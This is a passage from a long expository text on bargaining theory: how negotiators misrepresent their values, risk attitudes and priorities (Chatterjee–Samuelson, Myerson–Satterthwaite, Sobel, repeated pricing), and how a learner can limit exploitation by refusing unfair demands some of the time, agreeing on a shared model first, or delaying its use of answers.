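Alice and Bob cannot both be right about the cake. If the true probability of red is p, Alice gets 30p on average and Bob gets 30(1 − p). Alice does better than she would with half a cake only if p is above two thirds, and Bob only if p is below one third. At least one of them therefore does worse on average than with half a cake, and both do if p is between one third and two thirds.

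Critch answers that the players have already had the chance to learn from each other. He assumes that they know each other's beliefs, know that the other knows, and so on, and that neither wants to change its mind. If they still disagree, then under any policy without the bet, both will believe they could have done better.

Real negotiators often haven't reached that point. If Alice knows that Bob has tested the robot's sensors and she hasn't, she should move towards his view before she bets. Critch suggests she might give up some of her weight in return for what Bob knows, but leaves the design of such an exchange to later work.

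The weights can also shift because of luck. Suppose the three events really had a probability of 0.5 each, as Bob believed. There was still a 12.5% chance that all three would occur and leave him with 15% of the weight. If the next event then failed to occur, Alice's weight would fall from 85% to about 54%, because she gave that failure a probability of only 0.1. Over a long series, Bob would gain nearly all the weight, but the machine may make its most important decision before then.

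In the long run, the weight goes to whichever player predicts better, even if both are wrong. If the events have a true probability of 0.75, Alice's 0.9 predicts them better than Bob's 0.5, so Alice eventually gets almost all the weight. The manufacturer made the same kind of mistake when it became certain of the 70%, since it too could choose only between two wrong models.

A player who has lost most of its weight may want to leave. Critch points out that his theorem does not account for what each party could get without a deal. A policy that serves one player and ignores the other is also Pareto-optimal, but the other would never accept it. The players can choose initial weights so that both expect more from the machine than from their alternatives. But if Bob's weight later falls to 15%, he may be better off with his alternative, so the agreement will last only if he cannot withdraw. The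 players could set a minimum weight for each player, but they would then have to give up some bets they both want.

The machine also needs to know what the players believe and what they could get without a deal. Critch notes that Alice might exaggerate how good her alternative is so that Bob offers her a higher initial weight, or misstate her beliefs to gain more influence over the machine's decisions.

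## Why negotiators hide or distort their preferences

Alice could exaggerate how good her alternative to a deal was because Bob had no other source of information about it. Most negotiators are in her position. Their offers, refusals and answers are evidence about what they want. If they know the other side will use that evidence, they have a reason to shape it. Misrepresentation is speech or behaviour meant to make the other side infer false preferences. A negotiator can misrepresent its preferences without lying, by bidding low or turning down an offer it would have liked to accept.

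### Bidding below one's value

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a game in which a buyer and a seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two; otherwise there is no deal. The buyer's value v is the most it would pay, and the seller's cost c is the least it would accept. Each knows its own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 (in thousands of euros, say).

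Suppose the seller honestly asks for c, and the buyer's value is 0.9. If the buyer bids 0.9, it gets the object 90% of the time at an average price of 0.675, so it expects to gain 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.675) ≈ 0.20. If it bids 0.6, it gets the object 60% of the time at an average price of 0.45, so it expects to gain 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.45) = 0.27. The buyer therefore does better against an honest seller by bidding below its value.

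The seller has the same reason to ask for more than its cost, and each party has to allow for the other's exaggeration. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which

buyer's bid = ⅔·v + 1/12

seller's ask = ⅔·c + 1/4

The buyer's formula follows from the seller's. If sellers use theirs, their asks are spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A bid b in this range succeeds with probability (3/2)·(b − 1/4), and the average price after a successful bid is ¾·b + 1/16. The buyer's expected gain is therefore

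(3/2)·(b − 1/4)·(v − ¾·b − 1/16)

which is highest when b is ⅔·v + 1/12. A buyer with a value of 0.9 bids about 0.68 and can expect to gain 0.21. An honest bid would bring it only 0.16.

With these formulas, the parties trade only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. They miss 44% of the trades that would have benefited both. The missed trades are the ones with the smallest gains, so the parties still realise about 84% of the possible gains.

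### Taking the bids at face value

Suppose the buyer's value is 0.75 and the seller's cost is 0.55. The buyer bids 0.583 and the seller asks 0.617, so they don't trade, although a deal would have given them a combined gain of 0.2. A mediator who treated the bid and the ask as the true value and cost would conclude after every failed attempt that no price could have suited both parties, and would be wrong in 30% of those cases.

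A seller who takes bids at face value underestimates the buyer's value by v/3 − 1/12. The error rises from zero for a buyer with a value of 0.25 to 0.25 for a buyer with a value of 1, so the seller most underestimates the buyers who could pay most. More data would not help. After a thousand buyers, the seller would know the distribution of bids very precisely but would still underestimate values by an average of 0.125 among buyers who have any chance of trading.

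A seller who knows the buyer's formula can use it to calculate the buyer's value from its bid. A bid of 0.583 implies a value of 1.5 × 0.583 − 0.125 = 0.75, which is the buyer's true value. But the buyer uses this formula only if it expects the game to end after one round. If it expects the seller to work out its value and use it in the next sale, it will bid differently.

The seller also has to know which equilibrium the buyer is playing. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) describes two infinite families of equilibria for this game, ranging from the most efficient result attainable to no trade. In one simple equilibrium, the only possible price is 0.5. Buyers with a value of at least 0.5 bid 0.5, sellers with a cost of at most 0.5 ask 0.5, and all others make bids or asks that cannot succeed. Neither side can do better by changing its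 strategy, and together they realise 75% of the possible gains. A seller who applied the reversed formula here would estimate a value of 0.625 for every buyer who bid 0.5, though the true value could be anything from 0.5 to 1.

A more cautious seller would conclude only that the buyer's value is at least as high as its bid. This is true in both equilibria (except for bids too low to have any chance of success), because a buyer who bids above its value risks a loss and gains nothing. Cui and Yu use the same kind of reasoning to get their intervals for eBay sellers. But the conclusion is imprecise, since after a bid of 0.583 the buyer's value could still be anywhere from 0.583 to 1.

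Laboratory experiments suggest that people favour the equilibrium with linear formulas. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* reports eight experiments in which people captured a large part of the possible gains and behaved broadly as the linear equilibrium predicts. In *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998), each participant bargained for 50 rounds in settings where theory predicts heavy misrepresentation. Individual participants' bids and asks agreed well with Chatterjee and Samuelson's solution.

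This is encouraging for a learner correcting for low bids, but in an experiment the researchers can tell everyone the range of possible values. In a market, the seller has to estimate that range from the same bids it is trying to correct. The seller also cannot assume that every negotiator will bid low. The small language models that Shah and colleagues tested sometimes stated their reservation price early, and a seller that corrected this price upwards would ask for more than the buyer could pay.

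### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

The parties might hope to avoid these losses by choosing better rules. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules can eliminate them if the following conditions hold:

- One seller has a single indivisible object, and one buyer wants it.
- Each party knows only its own valuation. The two valuations are independent, and each can fall anywhere within some interval.
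- The two intervals overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, and money is worth the same to them whether or not they have the object.
- Neither has to take part, so each must expect at least to break even, given its own valuation.
- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which trade occurs exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

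Myerson and Satterthwaite could cover every possible procedure because of the revelation principle. If the parties have reached an equilibrium in some form of haggling, however complicated, a mediator could instead ask each of them privately for their valuation, work out what they would have done in the haggling, and impose the result. Lying to the mediator would be the same as switching to another strategy in the haggling, so neither party would gain by it. Researchers can therefore find out what haggling can achieve by studying only procedures in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

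A calculation with values between 0 and 1 shows why such procedures fail. A buyer with value v can pretend that its value is slightly lower. It then gains as much as a buyer with that lower value, plus the difference in value whenever it trades. To keep it honest, the procedure must let it gain at least this much by telling the truth. Its gain must therefore rise with v at a rate equal to its probability of trading. If every worthwhile trade happens, that probability is v, so the buyer must gain at least v²/2. The average of v²/2 over all buyers is 1/6.

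By the same argument, sellers must also gain 1/6 on average. Together the parties need 1/3, but the trades create only 1/6. The shortfall of 1/6 is the minimum subsidy that Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate for this case.

The parties can close the shortfall by giving up the least valuable trades. If they trade only when v exceeds c by at least g, they must receive (1 − g)³/3 to stay honest, and the trades create (1 − g)²·(1 + 2g)/6. The trades create enough to cover the required amount once g reaches 1/4. This is the gap in Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure yields higher total gains in this case. The parties can therefore achieve at most about 84% of the possible gains, however skilfully they interpret each other's offers.

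An outsider could remove the incentive to lie by giving each party, after each trade, half the difference between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. In effect, the buyer then pays the seller's ask and the seller receives the buyer's bid. Each party's own number affects only whether it trades, so neither can gain by misstating it. The outsider pays 1/6 on average, as the theorem requires.

People may misrepresent their preferences even when they have an incentive to be honest. *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining* (Parco and Murphy, 2012) reports an experiment that offered a bonus for settling. When the bonus was large enough, bidding one's true value was the best strategy whatever the other side did, but people still persistently shaded their bids. A learner therefore cannot assume that the other side is honest just because honesty would serve it best.

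### Where the theorem does not apply

If the ranges of the buyer's and supplier's possible reservation prices do not overlap, a fixed price can secure a deal without any learning or misrepresentation. In Zeng and Sycara's simulations, the supplier's reservation price was at most 49 and the buyer's at least 50, so a fixed price of 49.5 would have produced a deal every time.

Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception for valuations that can take only a few separate values. Suppose the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and all are equally likely. A trade is worthwhile only between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3. The rule "trade at a price of 2 if both agree" produces exactly those trades and gives nobody a reason to lie. If every value in between is also possible, however unlikely, no procedure is perfectly efficient, although a price of 2 would still come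 close. A program that models its opponent with two or three candidate valuations can therefore overestimate what honest bargaining will achieve.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also depends on participation being voluntary. They point to an earlier mechanism that achieves efficient trade without a subsidy but leaves some people expecting to lose by taking part. A company could require two of its departments to use such a mechanism, but an independent firm that expected to lose could refuse.

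In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) dropped the assumption about money and let the object be worth more to a party that has more money left. They show that efficient trade is possible if the parties' utilities do not depend too strongly on their private information. In a later version, they add that sufficiently large risk aversion or wealth effects also make it possible, and that realistic levels can be enough. These effects are probably small for a firm that buys one machine among hundreds, so the theorem should be a good guide there, but it may be too pessimistic for a family buying a house.

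The theorem also concerns a single object, while most negotiations cover several issues. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) covers the case of two parties and two assets, where each party's private information already has three dimensions.

### Pretending to be less afraid of risk

The parties could instead give their utility functions to a mediator, who picks the deal using the Nash bargaining solution. This would be fair if the reports were true. But the mediator has only the reports to go on, and a party can get a better deal by misreporting its utility function in certain ways.

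In Kıbrıs's negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country, the candidate wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. A candidate that dislikes risk ends up with a lower tariff, so it has a reason to hide that it dislikes risk. The table shows the tariff for each pair of preferences the two sides might report.

| | Union reports that it is risk-neutral | Union reports that it dislikes risk |
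| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate reports that it is risk-neutral | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Candidate reports that it dislikes risk | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The candidate gets a higher tariff by claiming to be risk-neutral, whatever the Union reports. The Union also does better by claiming to be risk-neutral, so both do, and they settle at one half. Crawford and Varian (1979) showed in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* that this holds for any two risk-averse parties who divide a single good under the Nash rule. Each does best by reporting the least risk-averse utility function that the mediator will believe, and they divide the good equally. The mediator therefore learns nothing from the reports about either party's real attitude to risk.

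This result depends on the mediator rejecting any claim to like risk. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, sees no reason why a party willing to lie should respect this limit, so his version also lets parties claim to like risk. If their claims together make a gamble look better than a compromise, a coin toss decides who gets everything.

In Gómez's example, a share s of the goods is worth √s to the first party and s to the second. Honest reports would give the first party one third. If neither party may claim to be risk-seeking, the first party gets one half, so the restriction favours the party that hides its risk aversion. Without the restriction, there are many equilibria, and the first party may get anything from a quarter to a half.

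The order in which the parties commit can determine which of these deals they reach. Suppose the second party declares that it is so fond of risk that even 70% of the goods would be worth only 0.5 to it, on a scale where all the goods are worth 1. The Nash rule always gives each party at least 0.5 on its reported scale, so the first party can either accept 30% or trigger the coin toss. It accepts, because 30% is worth √0.3 ≈ 0.55 to it and the coin toss only 0.5. A negotiator who convincingly says "give me 70% or I'll risk everything" is using the same tactic.

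### Lying about priorities

In a negotiation over several issues, parties can also misstate how much weight they give each issue. Suppose the buyer and seller in the machine sale report their preferences to a mediator who can choose any price from €100,000 to €120,000 and any delivery time from 2 to 10 weeks. If both are honest, the Nash rule selects €120,000 and 2 weeks, an outcome worth 0.7 to each.

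The buyer now claims its price weight is 0.7, the same as the seller's, when it is actually 0.3. On these reports, the two utilities add up to 1 in every deal. The reservation values of 0.3 and 0.4 leave 0.3 to share. The mediator splits this equally, so the seller should get 0.55 and the buyer 0.45 on its false scale. The buyer suggests about €115,700 with delivery in 2 weeks, which fits these numbers. This deal raises the buyer's true utility by 0.06 to 0.76 and lowers the seller's by 0.15.

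The seller has little reason to be suspicious. Most people in Thompson and Hastie's studies already assumed that the other side's interests were completely opposed to their own, and the buyer's lie confirms this belief. The buyer can even present fast delivery as a minor favour accepted instead of a lower price.

But the lie could also backfire. Under the reported preferences, a price of about €107,100 with delivery in 10 weeks is exactly as good for both parties as the deal the buyer wanted. If the mediator chose that deal, the buyer's true utility would be only 0.19, less than the used machine is worth to it. A negotiator that lies about its priorities therefore needs some control over the details of the deal, because it may otherwise get one that fits its reported preferences but not its true ones.

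#### When both parties lie

In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studied what happens when both parties choose their reports strategically. In his model, two parties divide several goods, and each reports a utility function and a way to break ties. A mediator then applies the Nash rule or one of several similar rules.

Suppose Ann and Ben divide a crate of apples and a crate of oranges, and get nothing if they disagree. Ann values the apples at 0.8 and the oranges at 0.2, while Ben values them at 0.6 and 0.4. If both are honest, the Nash rule gives Ann five sixths of the apples, and Ben gets the remaining apples and all the oranges. Ann's utility is 0.67 and Ben's is 0.5.

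Ben can do better by claiming that the apples are worth 0.75 to him. The rule then gives Ann only two thirds of the apples, and Ben's true utility rises to 0.6. Both being honest is therefore not an equilibrium.

Ann can protect herself by falsely reporting Ben's true values, 0.6 for the apples and 0.4 for the oranges, as her own. The Nash rule then guarantees her a share worth at least 0.5 by those values, whatever Ben reports. This leaves Ben at most 0.5, so he can't gain by lying. If Ben reports these values too, Ann's share can be worth at most 0.5 by them, and the share she likes best within that limit is five sixths of the apples. When both parties report 0.6 and 0.4 and ask the mediator to break ties in favour of this division, neither can gain by changing its report.

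Ann and Ben would reach the same division through a market. If each owned half of each crate, and apples cost one and a half times as much as oranges, Ann would trade all her oranges for apples and end up with five sixths of the apples. Sobel proved more generally that every division the parties could reach in a competitive market, if they started with equal incomes and traded according to their true preferences, is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game.

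Misreporting can therefore lead to an efficient deal and still mislead anyone who tries to learn the negotiators' preferences from their reports. Ann's report matches Ben's preferences instead of her own. An observer who believed both reports would conclude that the two have identical tastes and that it makes no difference who gets the apples.

Other equilibria also exist. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, warns that manipulation may even lead to an outcome off the Pareto frontier. With two parties, the link to the market is certain only if both report linear utility functions, as Ann and Ben did. Kıbrıs extended Sobel's result to parties who start with different goods, to groups of more than two, and to every bargaining rule that picks deals on the Pareto frontier and leaves nobody below their reservation value. With more than two parties, he has to assume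 that everyone prefers having some of each good to going without one of them.

To find her protective report, Ann also has to know the prices at which a market would balance, which depend on Ben's preferences. If she had only a rough estimate of these prices, her report would protect her only approximately. Sobel's result shows which pairs of reports would be stable, but two strangers who meet once have no obvious way to arrive at such a pair.

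### A buyer who expects to meet the seller again

Negotiators who deal with each other repeatedly have a further reason to misrepresent their preferences, because a seller can use a buyer's answer in one round to set the price in the next. Suppose a seller offers a buyer the same service two years in a row, naming a price each year that the buyer accepts or refuses. The service is worth 10 a year to some buyers and 4 to the others.

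If a buyer accepts a first price above 4, the seller knows that the service is worth 10 to this buyer and charges 10 in the second year. If the buyer refuses, the seller lowers its price to 4. The buyer discounts the second year by a factor δ. For a high-value buyer, accepting a first price p is therefore worth 10 − p, and refusing is worth δ·(10 − 4). It accepts only if

p ≤ 10 − 6δ

A high-value buyer accepts any price up to 10 if it doesn't care about the second year, up to 7 if it values that year half as much as the first (δ = 0.5), and up to 4 if it values both years equally. Low-value buyers also accept prices up to 4, so in the last case both kinds give the same answer to any price and the seller learns nothing about which kind it faces.

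Suppose that 30% of buyers have the high value and that the seller counts both years equally. The table shows what the seller earns on average if it starts with the highest price that high-value buyers accept.

| Buyer's discount factor | Highest first price accepted | Seller's average income over two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.00 | 8.80 |
| 0.25 | 8.50 | 8.35 |
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 7.90 |
| 0.9 | 4.60 | 7.18 |

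The seller could instead charge 4 in both years and earn 8 from every buyer. When the discount factor is above about 0.44, this is better than trying to learn buyers' preferences. The information would still be useful in the second year, but getting it requires such a low first price that the seller earns less overall.

The seller lowers its price after a refusal only because high-value buyers are fairly rare. If more than 40% of buyers had the high value and all of them refused the first price, the seller would earn more by demanding 10 in the second year. High-value buyers could no longer count on a discount, so some of them would accept a higher first price, and the seller would learn a little from each answer.

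A seller that assumes every refusal is sincere does worse. If a buyer who values the service at 10 strategically refuses a price of 8, this seller concludes that the service is worth less than 8 to that buyer. If the seller rules out a value of 10 completely, that one refusal could mislead it permanently.

#### How delay reveals information

The same limit of 10 − 6δ applies if the buyer needs the service only once and a refusal merely postpones the purchase. A high-value buyer loses more by waiting because its gain is larger, so willingness to wait is some evidence of a low value. The evidence is stronger when delay reduces the gain more. With δ = 0.25, a buyer who refuses 8 almost certainly has the low value, but with δ = 0.9 the refusal is no evidence of either value.

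*Bargaining with Incomplete Information* analyses a model in which delay is costly. In equilibrium, the parties reveal their private information gradually, and they do so faster when delay costs more. When the potential gains from trade are uniformly distributed, parties with high delay costs are at a disadvantage. This does not hold for every distribution, and in some models a party can benefit from a higher delay cost.

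Two identical series of refusals can give a negotiating program different information, depending on what the other side loses by refusing. A buyer whose workshop is standing idle loses money every week it holds out, so the seller should take its refusals seriously. Two programs that exchange a thousand offers in a minute lose almost nothing with each refusal, unless the deadline is close or the rules reduce the value of late deals.

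### Pricing algorithms and strategic buyers

Websites sell advertising space through automated exchanges, where the same advertisers buy repeatedly. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who names a price in each round and tries to learn what the space is worth to the buyer. The buyer knows the seller is trying to learn this and maximises its total surplus over all rounds.

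Amin and colleagues define strategic regret as the revenue a seller loses compared with what it would have earned from a truthful buyer. In the two-year example, a truthful buyer would bring the seller 8.80 on average. With a discount factor of 0.5, the most the seller can earn from a strategic buyer is 8, by charging 4 both times, so its strategic regret is 0.80.

Amin and colleagues present pricing algorithms whose regret per round falls towards zero over many rounds if the buyer discounts the future, like an advertiser who would rather show an advertisement today than next month. They also prove a lower limit on regret that rises as the buyer becomes more patient. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds under any algorithm, so the seller may lose as much per round after a million rounds as it did at the beginning.

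The algorithms succeed only when the seller is more patient than the buyer, because a patient buyer has more reason to hide its preferences. A buyer can lower its future prices by refusing offers it would like to accept, but it immediately loses the surplus from those purchases. A buyer that expects to return ten thousand times and cares about every occasion equally can still gain overall after hundreds of false refusals, while one that cares mainly about today may lose more from a single false refusal than it gains.

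*Repeated Contextual Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, a follow-up by Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, lets the buyer's value depend on a description of what is for sale. For example, an advertiser might pay more for an ad shown to people of a certain age or on a certain kind of page. A false refusal can then do more damage to the seller's model, because the seller also uses that refusal to estimate the buyer's value for similar items.

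Strategic behaviour can undermine even an auction format meant to encourage honesty. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or the seller's reserve price if that is higher. In a single auction, nobody can gain by bidding anything other than their true value, since a winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays. But if the seller uses bids to set reserve prices for later auctions, a high bid can raise what the bidder pays later, so bidders may gain by bidding below their true value. In *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020) study how a seller can learn from bids while keeping bidders honest.

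### Followers who mislead a leader

When a seller names a price and a buyer responds, they are playing a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to an action and a follower then chooses its response. The leader often has an advantage. For example, a seller that knows the buyer's preferences and can credibly refuse to bargain will offer terms that the buyer only just prefers to no deal.

If the leader has to learn the follower's preferences from its responses, the follower can gain the leader's advantage by responding as if it had different preferences. Suppose the manufacturer in the machine sale makes the same buyer a take-it-or-leave-it offer every month, with any price and delivery time in the usual range. The buyer's true reservation value is 0.3. If the manufacturer knew this, it could charge €120,000, deliver after more than 6 weeks, and leave the buyer with barely more than 0.3.

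The buyer instead refuses every offer worth less than 0.8 to it, and the manufacturer concludes that the buyer's reservation value is 0.8. The best offer the manufacturer can make to such a buyer is about €113,300 with delivery in 2 weeks. This is worth 0.47 to the manufacturer, more than the 0.4 it would get from another customer, so it makes this offer from then on, and the buyer has in effect chosen the terms.

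While the pretence lasts, the manufacturer cannot tell a buyer with a reservation value of 0.8 from one who only pretends to have it, so it has no sign that anything is wrong. A more powerful learning method would reach the same wrong conclusion, possibly sooner.

If the buyer held out for more than about 0.83, the manufacturer would prefer its other customer and stop making offers. The buyer therefore has to know roughly what the manufacturer's alternative is worth, and it may be as uncertain about this as the manufacturer is about the buyer. The buyer also goes without a machine it wants for every month it keeps up the pretence. In the last month, when it can no longer influence future prices, it would accept anything worth more than 0.3.

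## Ways to learn from a counterpart who may mislead

The manufacturer cannot detect a pretended reservation value from refusals alone, so it has to make pretending less profitable or look for evidence that a pretender would find expensive or impossible to produce.

### Refusing an unfair demand some of the time

Suppose the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 thinks 50 each is fair, but the proposer demands 60. If the responder always accepts such demands, proposers will keep making them. If it always refuses, it loses 40 each time, even when the proposer honestly has a different idea of what is fair.

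*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) describes a compromise from a novel by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the proposer demands 60 out of 100 instead of an even split, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 50/60, or 5/6. The proposer can then expect slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it would have done better to ask for 50. The responder still gets 40 most of the time.

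| Proposer demands | Responder accepts slightly less often than | Responder's average gain | Average loss to both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 83% | 33 | 17 |
| 70 | 71% | 21 | 29 |
| 90 | 56% | 6 | 44 |

*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed an earlier, more general form of the rule, which is to accept less than one's fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. In its example, two players get 8 each if they fail to cooperate. The first thinks 12 each would be fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. If the first player accepted 11 and 13, others would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor them. It can safely accept 10 and 11, because the second player then gets less than 12 and both still get more than 8.

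People in experiments behave somewhat like this. According to *Ultimatum Game*, an online overview, they almost always accept half of $10 and refuse more often as offers get lower. In an experiment described in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers refused offers of 30%, so a proposer who demanded 70% from them could expect little more than 35% on average. Individual farmers may not have acted at random, since a mixture of strict and lenient responders would produce the same figures. A proposer who doesn't know which kind of responder it faces has the same reason to be moderate.

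### What the responder has to know about the proposer

The rule depends on what the proposer really gains. Suppose two parties are dividing goods, and the responder knows what the proposer's share is worth to the proposer only from what the proposer reports. A proposer who gains 60 but reports 50 seems to be asking for no more than its fair share, so the responder accepts every time and the proposer gets the full 60.

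A lie can also change what seems fair. If a machine costs the seller €100,000 and is worth €200,000 to the buyer, a price of €150,000 splits the gain equally. If the seller claims a cost of €120,000, the price that seems fair rises to €160,000. The buyer then accepts with certainty, although the seller gains €60,000 and the buyer only €40,000.

The responder also has to take the proposer's alternatives into account. If the proposer's utility is u from its demand, f from the fair deal and r from no deal, the probability of acceptance must be below

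(f − r) / (u − r)

In the machine sale, suppose the buyer regards €120,000 and 2 weeks as fair, but the seller demands €120,000 and 6 weeks. The demand is worth 0.85 to the seller and the fair deal 0.7. If the buyer refuses, the seller can take another customer's order, worth 0.4. The buyer should accept the demand less than two thirds of the time, so that the seller expects less from it than from the fair deal. If the buyer ignored the other customer and accepted 82% of the time (0.7/0.85), the seller could expect about 0.77 from the demand, more than the fair deal's 0.7.

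Refusing much less often is enough when failure would badly hurt the proposer. *How to give in to threats* gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If a driver gets 5 by forcing the other to swerve, 2 from a fair arrangement and −100 from a crash, the other driver can swerve about 97% of the time and going straight will still be worse for the first driver than the fair arrangement.

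A responder that knows nothing about the proposer's payoffs should never give in, according to *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. With partial knowledge, it should choose a probability of accepting that is low enough to be safe. For example, if the responder knows only that the proposer's gain is between 50 and 75, and that a fair gain would be 50, it must accept less than two thirds of the time. This protects it against proposers who lie about their gain, but an honest proposer who gains only 50 is also refused more than a third of the time.

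A responder may not know exactly what the proposer has taken. Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* analyses such cases, including one in which voters must decide whether to remove a politician whose misconduct they can't fully observe.

### How a proposer can get around the refusals

A proposer loses little from a first refusal if it can make another offer. In a discussion of *How to give in to threats*, one reader describes a proposer who first demands 90 and then, if refused, offers an even split. If the responder accepts the first demand half the time and always accepts the second, the proposer gets 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 on average.

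The responder could refuse to consider any unfair offer after the first, but this wouldn't exclude the even split in this example, which is fair. It could instead refuse every unfair offer until the proposer's final one and use the random rule only then, but it would have to recognise which offer is final. It may also have to turn down a proposer who returns for a legitimate reason, such as another deal falling through. The readers who discuss the problem don't find a rule that allows for such cases and still resists exploitation.

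The responder also has to follow through on its refusals. Once the proposer has demanded 60, refusing means giving up 40, so the responder is tempted to announce the rule and then accept anyway. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who told his boss how likely he was to stay after each possible performance rating: 100% for the best, 90% for an average one, 70% for one below average and 50% if the boss put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die in private and stayed. The boss had to trust that he would have left after a bad roll. We also don't know whether the announcement affected the rating.

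The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, as a possible way to make AI systems' commitments verifiable. But proposers can make commitments too, and a proposer might say that it fixed its demand before it heard the responder's rule and can no longer change it. *How to give in to threats* recommends that the responder use the same probabilities anyway, because otherwise proposers would have a reason to commit early. A critic replies that a proposer has just as much reason to ignore the responder's rule as the responder has to ignore the proposer's commitment.

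The rule also assumes a standard of fairness. In the discussion *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026), one participant imagines Alice and Bob dividing apples. Bob demands a different split because his utility scale assigns 2 to each apple and Alice's assigns 1. His scale is arbitrary, so the utilities alone cannot show what is fair. A responder who refuses anything below 80 uses the same tactic as one who refuses anything below 50, and only an outside standard makes the second demand more reasonable.

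### Agreeing on a model before agreeing on a deal

Two honest negotiators can also fail because they model their situation differently. Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposes that they first agree on a common model and then use it to choose a deal. Each side reports its model. If the reports differ too much, each side does what it would have done anyway. Otherwise, they average the reports and follow the solution to the averaged model.

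Clifton's example is a noisy version of Chicken. Each of two agents can go straight or yield, and they do best if exactly one yields. In the true game, their combined payoff is the same whichever one yields. But each agent's estimate of how much agent 1 would gain by going straight while agent 2 yields is slightly off, with errors ε₁ and ε₂. An agent with a positive error concludes that agent 1 should go straight, and an agent with a negative error concludes that agent 2 should.

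By default, each agent acts on its own estimate. If the errors have the same sign, one goes straight and the other yields. If ε₁ is positive and ε₂ is negative, both go straight and collide. If the signs are reversed, both yield. The four sign combinations are equally likely, so the agents collide a quarter of the time.

Suppose ε₁ is 0.3 and ε₂ is −0.5, so that the agents would collide by default. If both report honestly, the average error is −0.1, and agent 1 yields. If agent 1 exaggerates by adding 0.5 to its report, the average becomes 0.15, and agent 2 has to yield. If agent 2 also exaggerates by 0.5 in its own favour, the exaggerations cancel, the average returns to −0.1, and the agents still avoid the collision.

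#### Why some reports must fail

If the agents accepted every pair of reports, each could exaggerate without limit and the average would be meaningless, so they need a cut-off beyond which they reject the reports. Clifton uses 8σ, where σ measures the size of the errors, a value he says he found by trial and error. The more an agent exaggerates, the higher the risk of a rejection, after which the two may collide.

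But honest estimates also differ, and the agents cannot tell an unusually large error from a lie. Suppose the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the agents reject any two reports that differ by more than 2σ. They would then reject about 16% of honest pairs, and about 26% of pairs in which one agent exaggerated by σ in its own favour. A higher cut-off would reject fewer honest pairs but accept larger lies. Clifton concludes that the agents have a reason to be honest only if they sometimes fail to agree on a model. Similarly, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that some worthwhile trades must fail.

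The rejections are harmful because they tend to happen when the estimates differ most. The errors are then especially likely to have opposite signs, which is when the default policies lead the agents to collide or both yield.

The cut-off of 8σ would hardly discourage the lies that Clifton's simulation allowed, because each agent could exaggerate by at most σ. With normally distributed errors, even if both agents exaggerated by σ, they would exceed the cut-off only about once in 90,000 plays, and Clifton simulated 1,000. In this example, the limit on exaggeration keeps the reports informative, but a real counterpart would have no such limit. Clifton suggests that developers optimise the cut-off during training.

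The agents also have to know roughly how large honest errors are to set a sensible cut-off. Averaging two models doesn't correct a mistake that both contain, and the method can't detect such a mistake because it compares the reports only with each other. Clifton gives the example of two agents that both underestimate the risk of false alarms about a nuclear launch. They might agree on a model in which it seems safe to put their weapons on a sensitive trigger.

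In practice, the models could be extremely complicated, and Clifton proposes extracting them from the agents' existing policies. Both developers must also choose to train their agents to use the method, and they have to bargain over which version to use, since different versions may favour different sides.

### Waiting before using an answer

If the seller waits before acting on a refusal, a buyer who refuses only to get a lower price must wait for it, so an impatient buyer will find this lie less attractive.

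Suppose a buyer needs a service every month that is worth 10 to it, but the seller thinks it may be worth only 4. The seller tests a price of 8 once and charges 4 for a while. If the buyer accepted the test price, the seller later raises the price to 10 for good. If the buyer refused, the price stays at 4. By refusing, the buyer loses 2 now and saves 6 a month once the waiting period is over. If it values each month γ times as much as the one before, and the seller first uses the answer after D months, the savings are worth

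6·γᴰ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and no waiting period (D = 1), they are worth 54, so the buyer refuses. After 33 months they are worth only about 1.9, so the buyer does better to accept.

| Buyer's monthly discount factor γ | Months the seller must wait |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 33 |
| 0.99 | 568 |

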